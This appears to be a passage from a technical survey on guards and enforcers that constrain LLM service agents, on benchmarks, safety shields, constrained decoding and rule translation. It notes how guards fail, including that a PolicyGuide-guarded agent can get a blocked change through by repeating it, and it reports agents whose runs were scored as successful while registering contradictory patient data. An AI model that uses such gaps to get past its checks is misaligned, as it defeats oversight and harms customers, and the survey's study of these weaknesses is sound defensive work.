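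A third benchmark, the similarly named SOP-Bench, has a faulty scorer that ignores the arguments of tool calls. When Qwen3 ran its patient-registration tasks without a guard, 68% of the runs scored as successful registered a patient with data that contradicted the agent's own lookups. Anand and colleagues left this benchmark out of their main results.

Llama's jump from 0 to 76 on the bank tasks contrasts with its results across the four MANTRA domains, where it passed 9% to 36% of tasks with text and 30% to 57% with changed probabilities. On AgentOrca, text worked better for every model. Changing the probabilities can also make runs longer. On the MANTRA retail tasks, the four open models proposed an average of 9 to 23 calls per task, compared with 3 to 10 without a guard.

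For some agents, MENTOR improved consistency more than average performance. Haiku succeeded in 67% of single airline runs with and without MENTOR, but with it, Haiku succeeded five times on a larger share of tasks. Consistency can also mean failing the same task every time. On MANTRA's food task, GPT-5.4 mini solved 95% of tasks at least once without a guard, but only 86% with MENTOR. A mistake in the formal rules would have this effect, because it would block the right call in every run.

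Several of the other guards did worse than no guard at all. The table shows the percentage of single runs that succeeded.

| Domain | Agent | Guard | No guard | With that guard | MENTOR, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Qwen3 | DynaGuard | 62 | 34 | 80 |
| Operations | Gemma 4 | DynaGuard | 63 | 39 | 84 |
| Food and patients | Gemma 4 | AgentSpec | 41 | 31 | 73 |
| Airline | Qwen3.6 | Progent | 63 | 55 | 67 |

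With a stronger agent, Qwen3.6, AgentSpec beat MENTOR in one of these domains, Operations. On these tasks, which include installing software, the agent succeeded in 84% of runs with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR's text.

### Guidance before the agent proposes a change

Even when MENTOR delivers its advice as text, it does so in response to a proposed call. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead gives the agent advice before it answers each customer message. A language model first turns the company's policy into a graph of steps. During the conversation, a second model records each customer request's progress through the graph and gives the agent the first step still missing.

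The experiments used GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, which checks the final database and what the agent told the customer. A task counted as a success only if all four runs succeeded. ToolGuard uses fixed programs to block forbidden calls. PolicyGuard is a model that checks each change to the database and explains what is missing when it blocks one.

| Guard | Airline: all | Airline: forbidden requests | Airline: permitted requests | Retail: all | Telecom: all |
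|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 75.0% | 19.2% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| ToolGuard | 52.0% | 87.5% | 19.2% | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 91.7% | 34.6% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

ToolGuard and PolicyGuard raised success only on the airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. Neither changed the success figure for permitted requests, though measured on single runs, ToolGuard cut success on them from 43% to 21%. PolicyGuide raised success on both kinds of task.

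The telecom domain shows why the timing of advice matters. The agent often has to guide customers through repairs on their own phones, in a fixed order, so there may be no database change for a guard to block. In a separate audit, the agent both solved the problem and followed the required order in 56% of runs with PolicyGuide, 18% with no guard and 13% with PolicyGuard. In retail, where most rules are simple conditions on a single change, PolicyGuide's lead could be due to chance.

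With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the extra guidance did not improve the airline results. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both reached 78%, compared with 72% without a guard. Tasks with PolicyGuide also took more than five times as long as without it, and its model calls cost 34 to 56 cents per task.

PolicyGuide offers no guarantee either. It intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the change will succeed. The model that tracks the steps can also misjudge them.

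### Separating the block from the advice

*LEANGUARD* provides the cleanest comparison, testing the same enforcer with a bare denial and with an explanation. The explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully after 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Agents still did not recover after most denials, though many of those denied actions may have been ones they should never have taken.

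More specific advice seems to help more. Anand and colleagues tested AgentSpec and MENTOR on the four MANTRA domains with four open models, using the same translation process to produce the rules for both. Averaged over all 16 combinations, the share of tasks with five successes was 32% with no guard, 33% with AgentSpec and 47% with MENTOR. We can't credit the whole 14-point difference between AgentSpec and MENTOR to advice, because MENTOR also rejects "done" while duties are open and uses a language model to interpret tool results.

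The quality of the advice matters too. When Kang and colleagues replaced PolicyGuide's graph with the plain policy text and kept everything else, including the advice before each answer, success on permitted requests fell to exactly the level without a guard in all three domains. When they instead put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the second model, success on permitted requests was no better than without a guard, and in retail it was much worse.

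On this evidence, blocking accounts for most of the gain on requests the agent should refuse. On permitted tasks, most of the gain comes from advice that names the next step and takes account of what the agent has already done. The exact shares are unknown because none of these experiments tested MENTOR's advice without also blocking forbidden calls.

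## Must a guaranteed rule cost task performance?

Even good advice can't help an agent finish a task within the rules if every way of finishing it breaks one. A rule leaves the best achievable performance unchanged only if at least one of the best ways to do the task obeys it. But real agents rarely find the best way, so enforcing a rule can still improve their results.

### The best permitted result

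Let f(τ) be a score for how well the agent did its task in trace τ, ignoring the rules. Let *T* be the set of all traces the agent could produce, and *C* the set of those that comply. Every trace in *C* is also in *T*, so

max f(τ) over *C* ≤ max f(τ) over *T*

The two sides are equal exactly when at least one of the highest-scoring traces complies with the rule. The same argument applies to strategies scored by their average result, which is more realistic because the agent doesn't control what its tools return.

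The argument changes if the score takes the rules into account, as utility does. A run that breaks a rule earns no utility, so enforcing the rule can never lower the best possible utility, however many customers go unserved. The utility gains that Kamath and colleagues report for Agent-C therefore do not rule out that its rules reduced task performance.

Enforcement can raise an agent's average result because the agent wasn't already choosing the best trace. Suppose an agent complies with the rules in 70 of 100 runs and finishes the task in 60 of those 70. It breaks a rule in the other 30 runs and finishes the task in 15 of them, so its overall completion rate is 75%. If an enforcer could replace each violating run with a new compliant one that succeeds as often as the other compliant runs, the completion rate would rise to 60/70, or 86%. This replacement helps whenever the agent succeeds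 more often in compliant runs than in violating ones. If the violations were useful shortcuts and the agent finished the task in 27 of those 30 runs, replacing them would lower the completion rate from 87% to 86%. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost accuracy when Elkoussy and Perez enforced a procedure with warnings.

In tests of MENTOR with text advice, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate rose in three of the four MANTRA domains and stayed level in the fourth. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in five runs, a rough measure of its best performance, fell in three domains, from 89% to 85%, 88% to 86% and 75% to 70%. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance. If the drops are real, the rules themselves probably didn't cause them, because MANTRA's score already requires the agent to follow the procedure. Mistaken blocks and failures to recover from a block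 are more likely causes.

### Four sources of cost

| Source | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | a reply due at 23:30 has to wait until 08:00 | a different rule or a different task |
| False blocks | the enforcer refuses a baggage change that the airline allows | a more accurate specification and better data |
| Failure to recover | the agent repeats a refused call until it runs out of calls | advice, training or a stronger model |
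| Time and tokens | the model writes a call that the enforcer discards | faster checks and fewer discarded calls |

Engineering can remove false blocks where the policy can be coded exactly and the program has access to the facts it needs, but it can't recover the performance lost to the rule itself. Even a transparent enforcer blocks wrongly if the written rule is stricter than the shop's actual policy, and some wrong decisions will remain wherever the policy depends on judgement. Advising the agent on its next step after a block makes it less likely to get stuck.

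The delay from enforcement depends mostly on whether the enforcer consults a language model. In one domain that Anand and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 took 0.59 seconds per proposed call with no guard and 0.73 seconds with MENTOR's text advice. Changing the token probabilities raised the time to 2.26 seconds. With Progent, whose language model can rewrite the rules after each allowed call, it took 30.7 seconds. Steps that the rule requires, such as logging in, also add time, even if the check itself is instant.

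### Quiet hours with two different deadlines

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's messages fall due at an even rate over 24 hours, and the agent may not send any between 21:00 and 08:00. About 458 messages (1,000 × 11/24) fall due in those 11 hours. A message due at 21:00 waits 11 hours and one due just before 08:00 hardly waits, so the delayed messages wait 5.5 hours on average.

If each message only has to go out by the next noon, none is late, because the agent sends the whole backlog at 08:00. By this measure, the rule does not reduce performance. If each message has to go out within two hours of falling due, every message due between 21:00 and 06:00 is late, which is 1,000 × 9/24 = 375 messages. Without quiet hours, the agent would send them all on time.

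For a deadline of *d* hours, up to 11, 1,000 × (11 − *d*)/24 messages are late, and improving the enforcer does not change this number. A six-hour deadline makes 208 late, and an 11-hour deadline makes none late.

The agent can plan ahead for some messages. If it knows by early evening which payment reminders fall due overnight, it can send them before 21:00. It can't do this for replies to customers who write at night.

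Two rules that don't reduce task performance separately can reduce it together. Suppose the shop also limits the agent to 100 messages an hour. This limit alone delays nothing, because only about 42 messages an hour fall due. But with quiet hours, the agent has to send 625 messages between 08:00 and noon to meet the deadline, including 458 from the night and 167 that fall due during the morning. It can send only 400 in that time, so 225 are late.

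### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training from a safety property in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment. Like MENTOR, their method solves a game, in which a state is winning if the agent can stay safe from there whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice.

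In one of their examples, a valve lets water into a 100-litre tank. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds, much like a cooldown. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before the agent may close it again. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

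Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given its model of the environment. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make a violation unavoidable. The real environment may be safer than the model, so the shield can block safe actions. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres, even if this would be safe because water flows into the real tank at only 1 litre per second.

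A shield is maximally permissive if it allows everything that any correct shield could allow. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that such shields can be computed efficiently for prohibitions, but that obligations are harder. Suppose an agent must eventually send a receipt but may look things up first. A shield that allows ten lookups before requiring the receipt is correct, but one that allows eleven is also correct and more permissive. No correct shield is maximally permissive here, because any limit on lookups can be raised, and a shield that allows endless lookups no longer enforces the obligation. Limiting the length of the run solves this problem, because the shield can then allow lookups until the last moment at which the receipt is still certain to go out.

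*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent learns to act optimally with a perfect safety filter in place, it earns as much reward in the long run as the best agent that never breaks the rule. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Because the filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones, the filtered agent can do everything that the best safe agent can do.

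This theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* agent, not the best unrestricted one. It shows that a filter need not lower performance any further than the rule itself does. It assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, that the environment's behaviour does not change over time, and that the filter stays in place after training. In earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues, an agent unaware of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions, much as language-model agents repeat blocked calls.

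In two simulated driving tasks, their strictest filter prevented every violation. The filtered agent matched an unfiltered one in the first task and earned more reward in the second. However, hitting a wall ended the unfiltered agent's run, so breaking the rule already reduced its future reward. In tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot and car also lost reward for crashing. In such tasks, the behaviour that earns the most reward mostly follows the rule anyway. These results are therefore little evidence about rules that conflict with earning reward, such as quiet hours when a reply is due within two hours.

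The tests by Alshiekh and colleagues also show that reward depends on how the shield replaces a blocked action. In one grid world, the robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions, so that the shield could use the robot's second or third choice, and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path.

The later paper *Follow the STARs* deals with obligations, such as a robot's duty to keep returning to a charging station. Its shield raises the probability of actions that help meet the obligation, by an amount the user can adjust. If the robot can always get from any winning state to any other, a small enough increase keeps its expected reward as close as desired to the *unrestricted* optimum, but the robot then visits the charging station less often. A service agent can't rely on this result, because its runs are short and it can't return to an earlier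 state after issuing a refund.

Other researchers relax the guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows violations up to a chosen probability. The agent's reward gets closer to the best possible within that limit as the method's risk estimate becomes more accurate. *ProSh* (2025) limits the expected cost of violations and proves that some shielded agent earns the most reward possible under the limit. Both results compare the agent with the best agent that obeys the limit, rather than with the best unrestricted agent.

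### How masking tokens distorts a model's choices

Constrained generation relies on masking, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Masking guarantees a valid output, but it does not account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund to PayPal, which the shop's rules forbid. The model gives 90% probability to starting a refund and 10% to transferring the customer to a human. If it starts a refund, it chooses PayPal with 98% probability and the original card with 2%.

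| Call | No enforcement | Masking | Original odds among permitted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund to PayPal | 88.2% | 0% | 0% |
| refund to the original card | 1.8% | 90% | 15% |
| transfer to a human | 10% | 10% | 85% |

Both first steps are allowed, so the mask doesn't change them. Once the model has started a refund, the mask removes PayPal, and the original card's probability rises from 2% to 100%. Without the mask, the model is more than five times as likely to make a transfer as to refund the card, but with it, the model refunds the card nine times out of ten. The last column shows the probabilities if an enforcer excluded only the forbidden call and kept the model's odds between the card and the transfer.

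The distortion can be larger in longer outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 17 permitted strings that the model considers equally likely. Masking gives one of them a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, because it is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can produce outputs that are grammatical but improbable under the model, and so of low quality. Their alternative, ASAp, uses earlier samples to estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to a valid ending. With enough samples, it produces valid outputs in the same relative proportions as the unconstrained model, as in the last column of the table. Park and colleagues found that ASAp often produced likelier outputs than masking did. But ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge,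 according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

Newer methods reduce this loss. Özgü and colleagues train a small program that estimates the chance of a valid ending from information the masking software already has. The program brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the model's own probabilities than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, and took at most 25% longer. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place and rewards good complete outputs, much as Oh and colleagues train an agent with its filter in place.

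An enforcer can also avoid the distortion by letting the model finish a call, discarding the whole call if it breaks a rule, and drawing another. In the refund example, this gives exactly the 15% and 85% in the last column. Agent-C's resampling mode works roughly this way, but not at temperature 0, the setting used for most of the models in its tests. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) preserves the model's odds exactly and saves time by ruling out beginnings that have already failed.

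### Does masking make answers worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does not in itself harm reasoning. Let *P* be the model's original probability of writing the right answer after some fixed reasoning. Let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the share of probability that the mask leaves at each step of that answer. If the mask permits the right answer, its new probability is

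*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …)

No *Z* is greater than 1, so the right answer can't become less likely.

This doesn't contradict the results on distortion, because the two compare masking with different baselines. In the refund example, the transfer to a human has a 10% chance with or without masking. If the transfer is the right call, masking has moved all of PayPal's probability to the wrong call, whereas keeping the model's own odds would have raised the transfer to 85%.

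Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles. When the prompt and required format stayed the same, masking generally maintained or improved accuracy. On one puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% when it reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer. Masking the extracted answer raised the score to 89.9%. When the model had to put its reasoning inside JSON, a structured format, it averaged 77% even with masking, and scores varied widely between prompts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses to the prompt and format, not to masking.

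Constraints on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

These results apply only partly to agents. In the tests, a permitted answer was either right or wrong, but a permitted tool call can have lasting effects. An agent also learns that something is wrong when its call is refused, and may then transfer the customer to a human, but it gets no such signal when PayPal is masked out of the call.

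### The case for safety at no cost

Many company rules control how an agent does a task, not whether it may do it. For these rules, there is usually a compliant way to complete the task. An enforcer can leave that option open, a capable agent can follow it, and the checks take little time. Under these conditions, a guaranteed rule would not lower the task completion rate.

Whether a compliant route exists depends on the task, as the two deadlines for the shop's messages show. In the ContrAgent tests, completion of permitted tasks barely changed. But the benchmark classified those requests as permitted in advance, so the result applies only when a compliant route exists and doesn't show how often that happens.

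Leaving an agent a compliant way to finish its task is realistic for some rules but not for others. Reddy and colleagues built a cancellation gate that made no wrong blocks, but nearly all the blocks by their baggage gate were wrong. A company therefore has to test each rule separately.

The assumption that the agent will follow the permitted route is less well supported. The theorem by Oh and colleagues applies only to an agent trained to optimality with the filter in place. In most of the experiments on language-model agents, the model first encounters the enforcer during the task.

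The assumption about time holds for simple checks but fails for enforcers that call another model at every step.

### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the inequality between *C* and *T*. Enforcement helps weak agents by preventing mistakes. Better agents make fewer mistakes, so they gain less from enforcement but still lose performance to the rule.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit shrinks as models get stronger. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints matching the task's goal helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. Agent-C's utility gains follow the same pattern. But strong models can still gain, as GPT-5.2 did from the gates that Reddy and colleagues built.

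A loss remains on only some tasks. For an agent that always finds the best route, the loss from enforcement equals the gap between the best result in *T* and the best in *C*. If one of the best routes complies with the rule, that gap is zero. If none complies, agents good enough to find the best routes will lose the full gap.

Guaranteeing a rule can also reduce task performance more than the rule itself does, as with the card holds that the agent must release. Suppose 10,000 customers each need a hold, and the agent's single attempt to release it fails once in 10,000 times. Without an enforcer, the agent would serve every customer and leave about one hold in place. With an enforcer that guarantees every release but has no reliable fallback, the agent would serve none. To serve customers, the shop would have to accept a small probability of violation.

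## How can an agent satisfy the written rules and still do harm?

An enforcer can guarantee only that the recorded trace obeys the specification, so an agent can still do harm if the specification doesn't match what the company wanted or the trace doesn't match what happened. Suppose customer 17 pays for order 501 by bank transfer on Monday evening, but the bank doesn't report the payment until Wednesday. On Tuesday at 16:42, the shop's agent sees that the order is still marked unpaid and sends a second reminder. The customer has logged in, 24 hours have passed and it is daytime, so the agent follows all three rules while demanding money from someone who has already paid. A fourth rule against reminding customers who have paid wouldn't help, because the enforcer would check it against the same outdated record.

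### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 158 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods. Both groups made similar mistakes, most often when translating English into LTL. The project began after a research talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

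One question asked students to translate "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." A shop might have a rule of the same form: if a customer ever reports fraud, refunds must always be frozen. There are two plausible formulas:

- ◇*report* → □*frozen*
- □(*report* → □*frozen*)

The first formula follows the English word for word, but it requires the freeze to start at the first step of the run, before anyone has reported fraud. Since the enforcer can't prevent a customer from reporting fraud, it could guarantee this rule only by freezing every refund from the start. The second formula requires the freeze to start when the report arrives, which is almost certainly what the shop meant.

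### Translation by language models

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 LTL formulas, wrote four English descriptions of each, and asked models to recover the formula. A translation counted as correct if it accepted exactly the same traces as the original. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 63%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and nested more operators. The successors to both models may do better.

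Most company rules are simpler than these formulas, some of which nest temporal operators nine levels deep. But Opus 4.7 also got only 69% right on an older set of 43 formulas with less nesting, or 76% with a few examples in the prompt. Some of the errors on the new benchmark came from unclear English. The researchers checked the paraphrases that every model got wrong and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points.

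Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* that restricting the output to valid formulas doesn't solve the problem, because a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. One of their translators asks a small model fixed questions about an instruction to a robot, such as whether it forbids a place and which one. A program then inserts the answers into ready-made formulas. On a benchmark for a mine rover, their approach made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tested.

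A company could write its own rules with a similar form, such as "The agent may do ___ only after ___ for the same customer." An expert would check the formula behind the form once, so later mistakes could only come from filling in the blanks incorrectly or choosing the wrong form. Rules that fit none of the forms would still need their own formulas.

Bayat and colleagues also translate each formula back into English, using fixed grammatical rules, and ask the user to confirm it. This catches many errors but could miss the one in the fraud rule. The first formula would become something like "if a report eventually happens, refunds are always frozen", which sounds just like the original sentence. An example trace would make the difference clearer, because a manager doesn't need to read logic to say whether a refund on Monday broke the shop's policy when the fraud report came on Tuesday.

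### Rules that models wrote for enforcers

Kamath and colleagues tested whether rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 could replace their own in Agent-C. Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks with either set of rules.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, since the test covered only one small agent model and one policy. It also left out the adversarial tasks, where a flaw such as Sonnet's acceptance of any customer's e-mail login would matter most, because a customer who asks only about their own orders would never expose it.

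Anand and colleagues compared several models as rule writers for MENTOR. To test the rules one model instance writes, a second instance reads the manual, invents example traces and labels each one as compliant or not. A program runs the formal rules on these traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The first instance then corrects the rules or disputes the label, and a third settles any remaining disputes. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but all three instances normally run on Claude Opus 5, so the same misreading of the manual could appear in both the rules and the labels.

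The table shows the percentage of tasks in which three runs out of three succeeded, depending on which model wrote the rules.

| Rule writer | Operations: Llama 3.1 | Operations: Qwen3 | Operations: Gemma 4 | Retail: Llama 3.1 | Retail: Qwen3 | Retail: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 64 | 75 | 28 | 39 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 68 | 79 | 9 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9 | 34 | 68 | 25 | 46 | 32 |

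In the Operations domain, a weaker rule writer lowered the Qwen3 agent's score by about 30 points. With Sonnet's rules, the agent did roughly as well as it did with no guard. Without a guard, it passed 28% of tasks in one set of runs and 45% in another, on a stricter measure that requires five successes. In retail, the choice of rule writer made little difference to Qwen3 and Gemma 4, but GPT-5.5's rules cut Llama's score to 9%. A company therefore can't assume that a model that wrote good rules for one manual will write good rules for the next.

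In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records into Cedar, a policy language. A program checked the translated rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model judged whether they matched the original policy. An earlier project had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules.

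Mondl and colleagues applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The paper treats a high block rate as good coverage, but a policy that was far too strict would also score well. The two rules that fired most often require the user to confirm a change first. The agent in a recording can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work the agent could still complete.

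Some of the Cedar rules also replace the original requirement with one that is easier to check. The policy requires the agent to keep its queries narrow, and the Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 entries at once. This rule allows a request for 40 entries that the agent doesn't need, and it delays a doctor who needs 60. Cedar doesn't store past calls, so a separate program works out facts such as whether a call repeats an earlier one. Cedar's checks don't cover errors in that program. Mondl and colleagues leave true temporal rules to future work.

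### Translations with a statistical guarantee

Some methods measure how reliable a translation is. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) either accepts a formula or withholds it, and gives each formula a suspicion score based on two tests. In the first, a model translates the formula back into English and another model compares the result with the original instruction. In the second, the translator repeats the translation five times, and the score rises if the formulas disagree.

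The researchers then choose the highest acceptable score using instructions whose correct formulas they already know. With *n* such examples, *k* of them wrong but accepted, the threshold must satisfy

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted risk. With 600 examples and α = 10%, the system may accept at most 59 wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the examples, the expected share of instructions that lead to an accepted wrong formula is then at most 10%.

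That share is out of all instructions, including those whose formulas the system withholds. At a risk level of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas that GPT-5.2, an older model, wrote for rules with time intervals. Up to 10/34.7, or 29%, of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong without breaking the guarantee. For plain LTL, GPT-5.2 got 50% to 65% of the formulas wrong, depending on difficulty, and the system accepted none at the same risk level.

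Repetition doesn't expose every error, since 37.5% of the formulas were still wrong when all the attempts agreed. Wang and colleagues also found 114 instructions in the benchmark with conflicting correct answers, so no method could reliably choose the right one from the wording alone. In such cases, somebody has to ask what the author meant. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) constructs the formula by answering a series of questions, passes uncertain ones to a second model, and asks the user if that model can't settle them.

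These methods suit robots that receive new instructions all day better than a shop that translates one manual into rules. If each of 20 rules has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. The shop would do better to have someone who knows the policy review every rule, using the scores to decide which need the most attention.

### Labels and confirmations that may be false

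A correct rule gives the wrong verdict if the enforcer has the wrong facts. MENTOR's travel rule allows business class only for an urgent reason. A language model, called the labeller, reads the user's request and records whether there is one. If the user writes "I'd like to get there quickly" and the labeller records this as urgent, the request meets the rule's urgency condition, and the solver can't detect the mistake.

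Anand and colleagues measured the labeller's effect by changing only that model. In a domain where agents feed and treat patients, the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 agents succeeded in all three runs on 80% and 79% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With five open models as labellers, these figures fell to between 2% and 9%. Without any guard, the same agents passed 23% to 44% of tasks even on the stricter five-run measure, so wrong labels made MENTOR far worse than no guard. In retail, the choice of labeller changed the results by only a few points.

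The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate GPT-4.1's labels, using examples from other domains. With this labeller, the two agents passed 68% and 60% of the patient tasks. A company could use such a model to avoid paying for each label, but the model may also learn GPT-4.1's mistakes. Where possible, tools should return facts such as a distance or an order status as structured data, which needs no labeller.

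Records of consent are a harder case because the agent may write them itself, as with Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool. Suppose a customer answers a proposal to exchange two kettles with "Yes, but only the blue one." If the agent records a confirmation and exchanges both, the trace satisfies the rule that approval must come before an exchange, even though the customer agreed to exchange only one.

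Mondl and colleagues use a record that depends less on the agent. One of their rules permits a change to a patient's data only after the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it in the latest message. The evidence comes partly from the user's words, although a program still has to decide what counts as a confirmation. Another of their rules relies more on the agent. It permits access to health data only if the call's "purpose" argument is "patient care", and the agent fills in that argument.

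A confirmation button would be more reliable for the shop. The customer's screen could show the exact items and price, and a click would send those details to the enforcer without passing through the model. The enforcer would then allow one exchange, and only with those details. The agent could no longer create the record by mistake. However, the customer would have to make an extra click, the button wouldn't work over the phone, and it couldn't ensure that the customer had read the screen.

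### Replies and actions that the enforcer doesn't see

An agent can do harm without calling any tool. The shop's agent might promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or include an internal note about suspected fraud in its reply. Anand and colleagues concede that MENTOR can't ensure the agent's text is correct. Mondl and colleagues translated a medical policy into Cedar, but five of its seven privacy rules have no Cedar version because they concern what the agent writes. These include rules against pasting full records into a reply and helping anyone re-identify a patient.

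The shop could make sending a reply a tool call, so that the enforcer can hold it back. The enforcer would still need a model to judge the wording, and that model would make some errors. The shop can protect confidential data more reliably by keeping it from the agent's model. If the order tool returns only the last four digits of a card number, the agent can't disclose the rest. This doesn't help with promises, so the shop may need a person to review messages that mention refunds.

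A checker that ignores the arguments of tool calls can miss serious errors even when the trace contains every call, as SOP-Bench's scorer did. The benchmark's simulated registration tool ignores what the agent enters, such as a patient's insurance status, and returns the correct stored answer. In 48% of the runs without a guard that were scored as successful, Llama 3.1 registered patients with data that contradicted its own lookups. Qwen3 often did this too. A real registration tool would have stored the wrong data.

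With MENTOR's text advice, Anand and colleagues found no such registrations among the successful runs, because one of its rules compares the submitted values with the lookup results. In the shop, the rule "A manager must approve before a refund" would similarly let the agent refund $200 after the manager approved $20, so it must also check that the order number and amount match the approval.

Other people and programs may also act outside the trace. If a shop employee reminds customer 17 by phone at noon and the agent sends a reminder at 16:42, each has followed the cooldown according to their own records. The shop can fix this by enforcing the cooldown in the one service that sends all messages and requiring staff to log their calls there. It should also not give the agent any password that would let it reach the customer another way. Because Dogwood keeps separate session histories, agents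 can miss each other's actions in a similar way.

### Time zones, clocks and late results

Quiet hours depend on the customer's local time, not the shop's. At 08:30 in New York, it is 05:30 in Los Angeles. The shop can store a time zone for each customer, but people move and travel. If the shop doesn't know where in the mainland United States a customer is, the safe choice is to send messages only when it is outside quiet hours in every mainland zone. That leaves 11:00 to 21:00 New York time, or 10 hours a day instead of 13. A message with a short deadline may then be late because of missing data rather than the rule itself.

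Clock errors can shorten a cooldown. Suppose the clock used to record Monday's reminder was five minutes slow, so a message sent at 16:42 was logged at 16:37. An enforcer with a correct clock would then allow the next reminder on Tuesday at 16:37, five minutes early. If every clock may be wrong by up to five minutes in either direction, the enforcer has to wait 24 hours and 10 minutes to be sure that a full 24 hours have passed.

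Changes to summer time cause a larger error. When the clocks go forward overnight, 16:42 on Saturday and 16:42 on Sunday are only 23 hours apart. The enforcer should therefore measure cooldowns in UTC, which has no summer time, and use local time only for quiet hours.

Results can also arrive late. Suppose the messaging service sends a reminder, but its reply takes so long that the tool reports an error. The customer has received the reminder, but the trace shows a failed call. If the cooldown counts only successful calls, the agent can send another reminder right away.

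The trace needs a third result, "unknown", for such cases. When a rule forbids repeating an action, the enforcer should assume an unknown call happened. When a rule requires an earlier action, such as a manager's approval, the enforcer should assume an unknown call didn't happen. This is safe but causes some false blocks, since some of the unknown reminders never went out. The shop can reduce these by checking with the messaging service later and correcting the trace. It can also give every message a unique number, so that the service recognises a repeated request and doesn't send the message twice.

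### Changes between the check and the action

Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data. This assumption can fail when several agents run at once, even if each enforcer works correctly. Suppose the shop allows $500 of refunds a day and has already paid out $400. Two agents each propose an $80 refund at the same moment. Both enforcers read the $400 total, calculate a new total of $480 and allow the refund, which brings the day's total to $560.

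To prevent this, the enforcer can reserve the money as part of the check. It adds the $80 to a shared total in a single database operation that no other check can interrupt, and only then lets the refund tool run. The second check then starts from $480, and the enforcer refuses the refund because it would bring the total to $560. If the first refund fails, the enforcer releases the reservation. Until then, the second customer has to wait for a refund that the budget could have covered.

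A reservation works only for data that the shop controls. A customer can opt out just after the enforcer approves a reminder, while it is still waiting in a queue. The messaging service can check the opt-out list again right before sending, which shortens the gap to a fraction of a second. Once the service hands the message to the phone network, the shop can't take it back.
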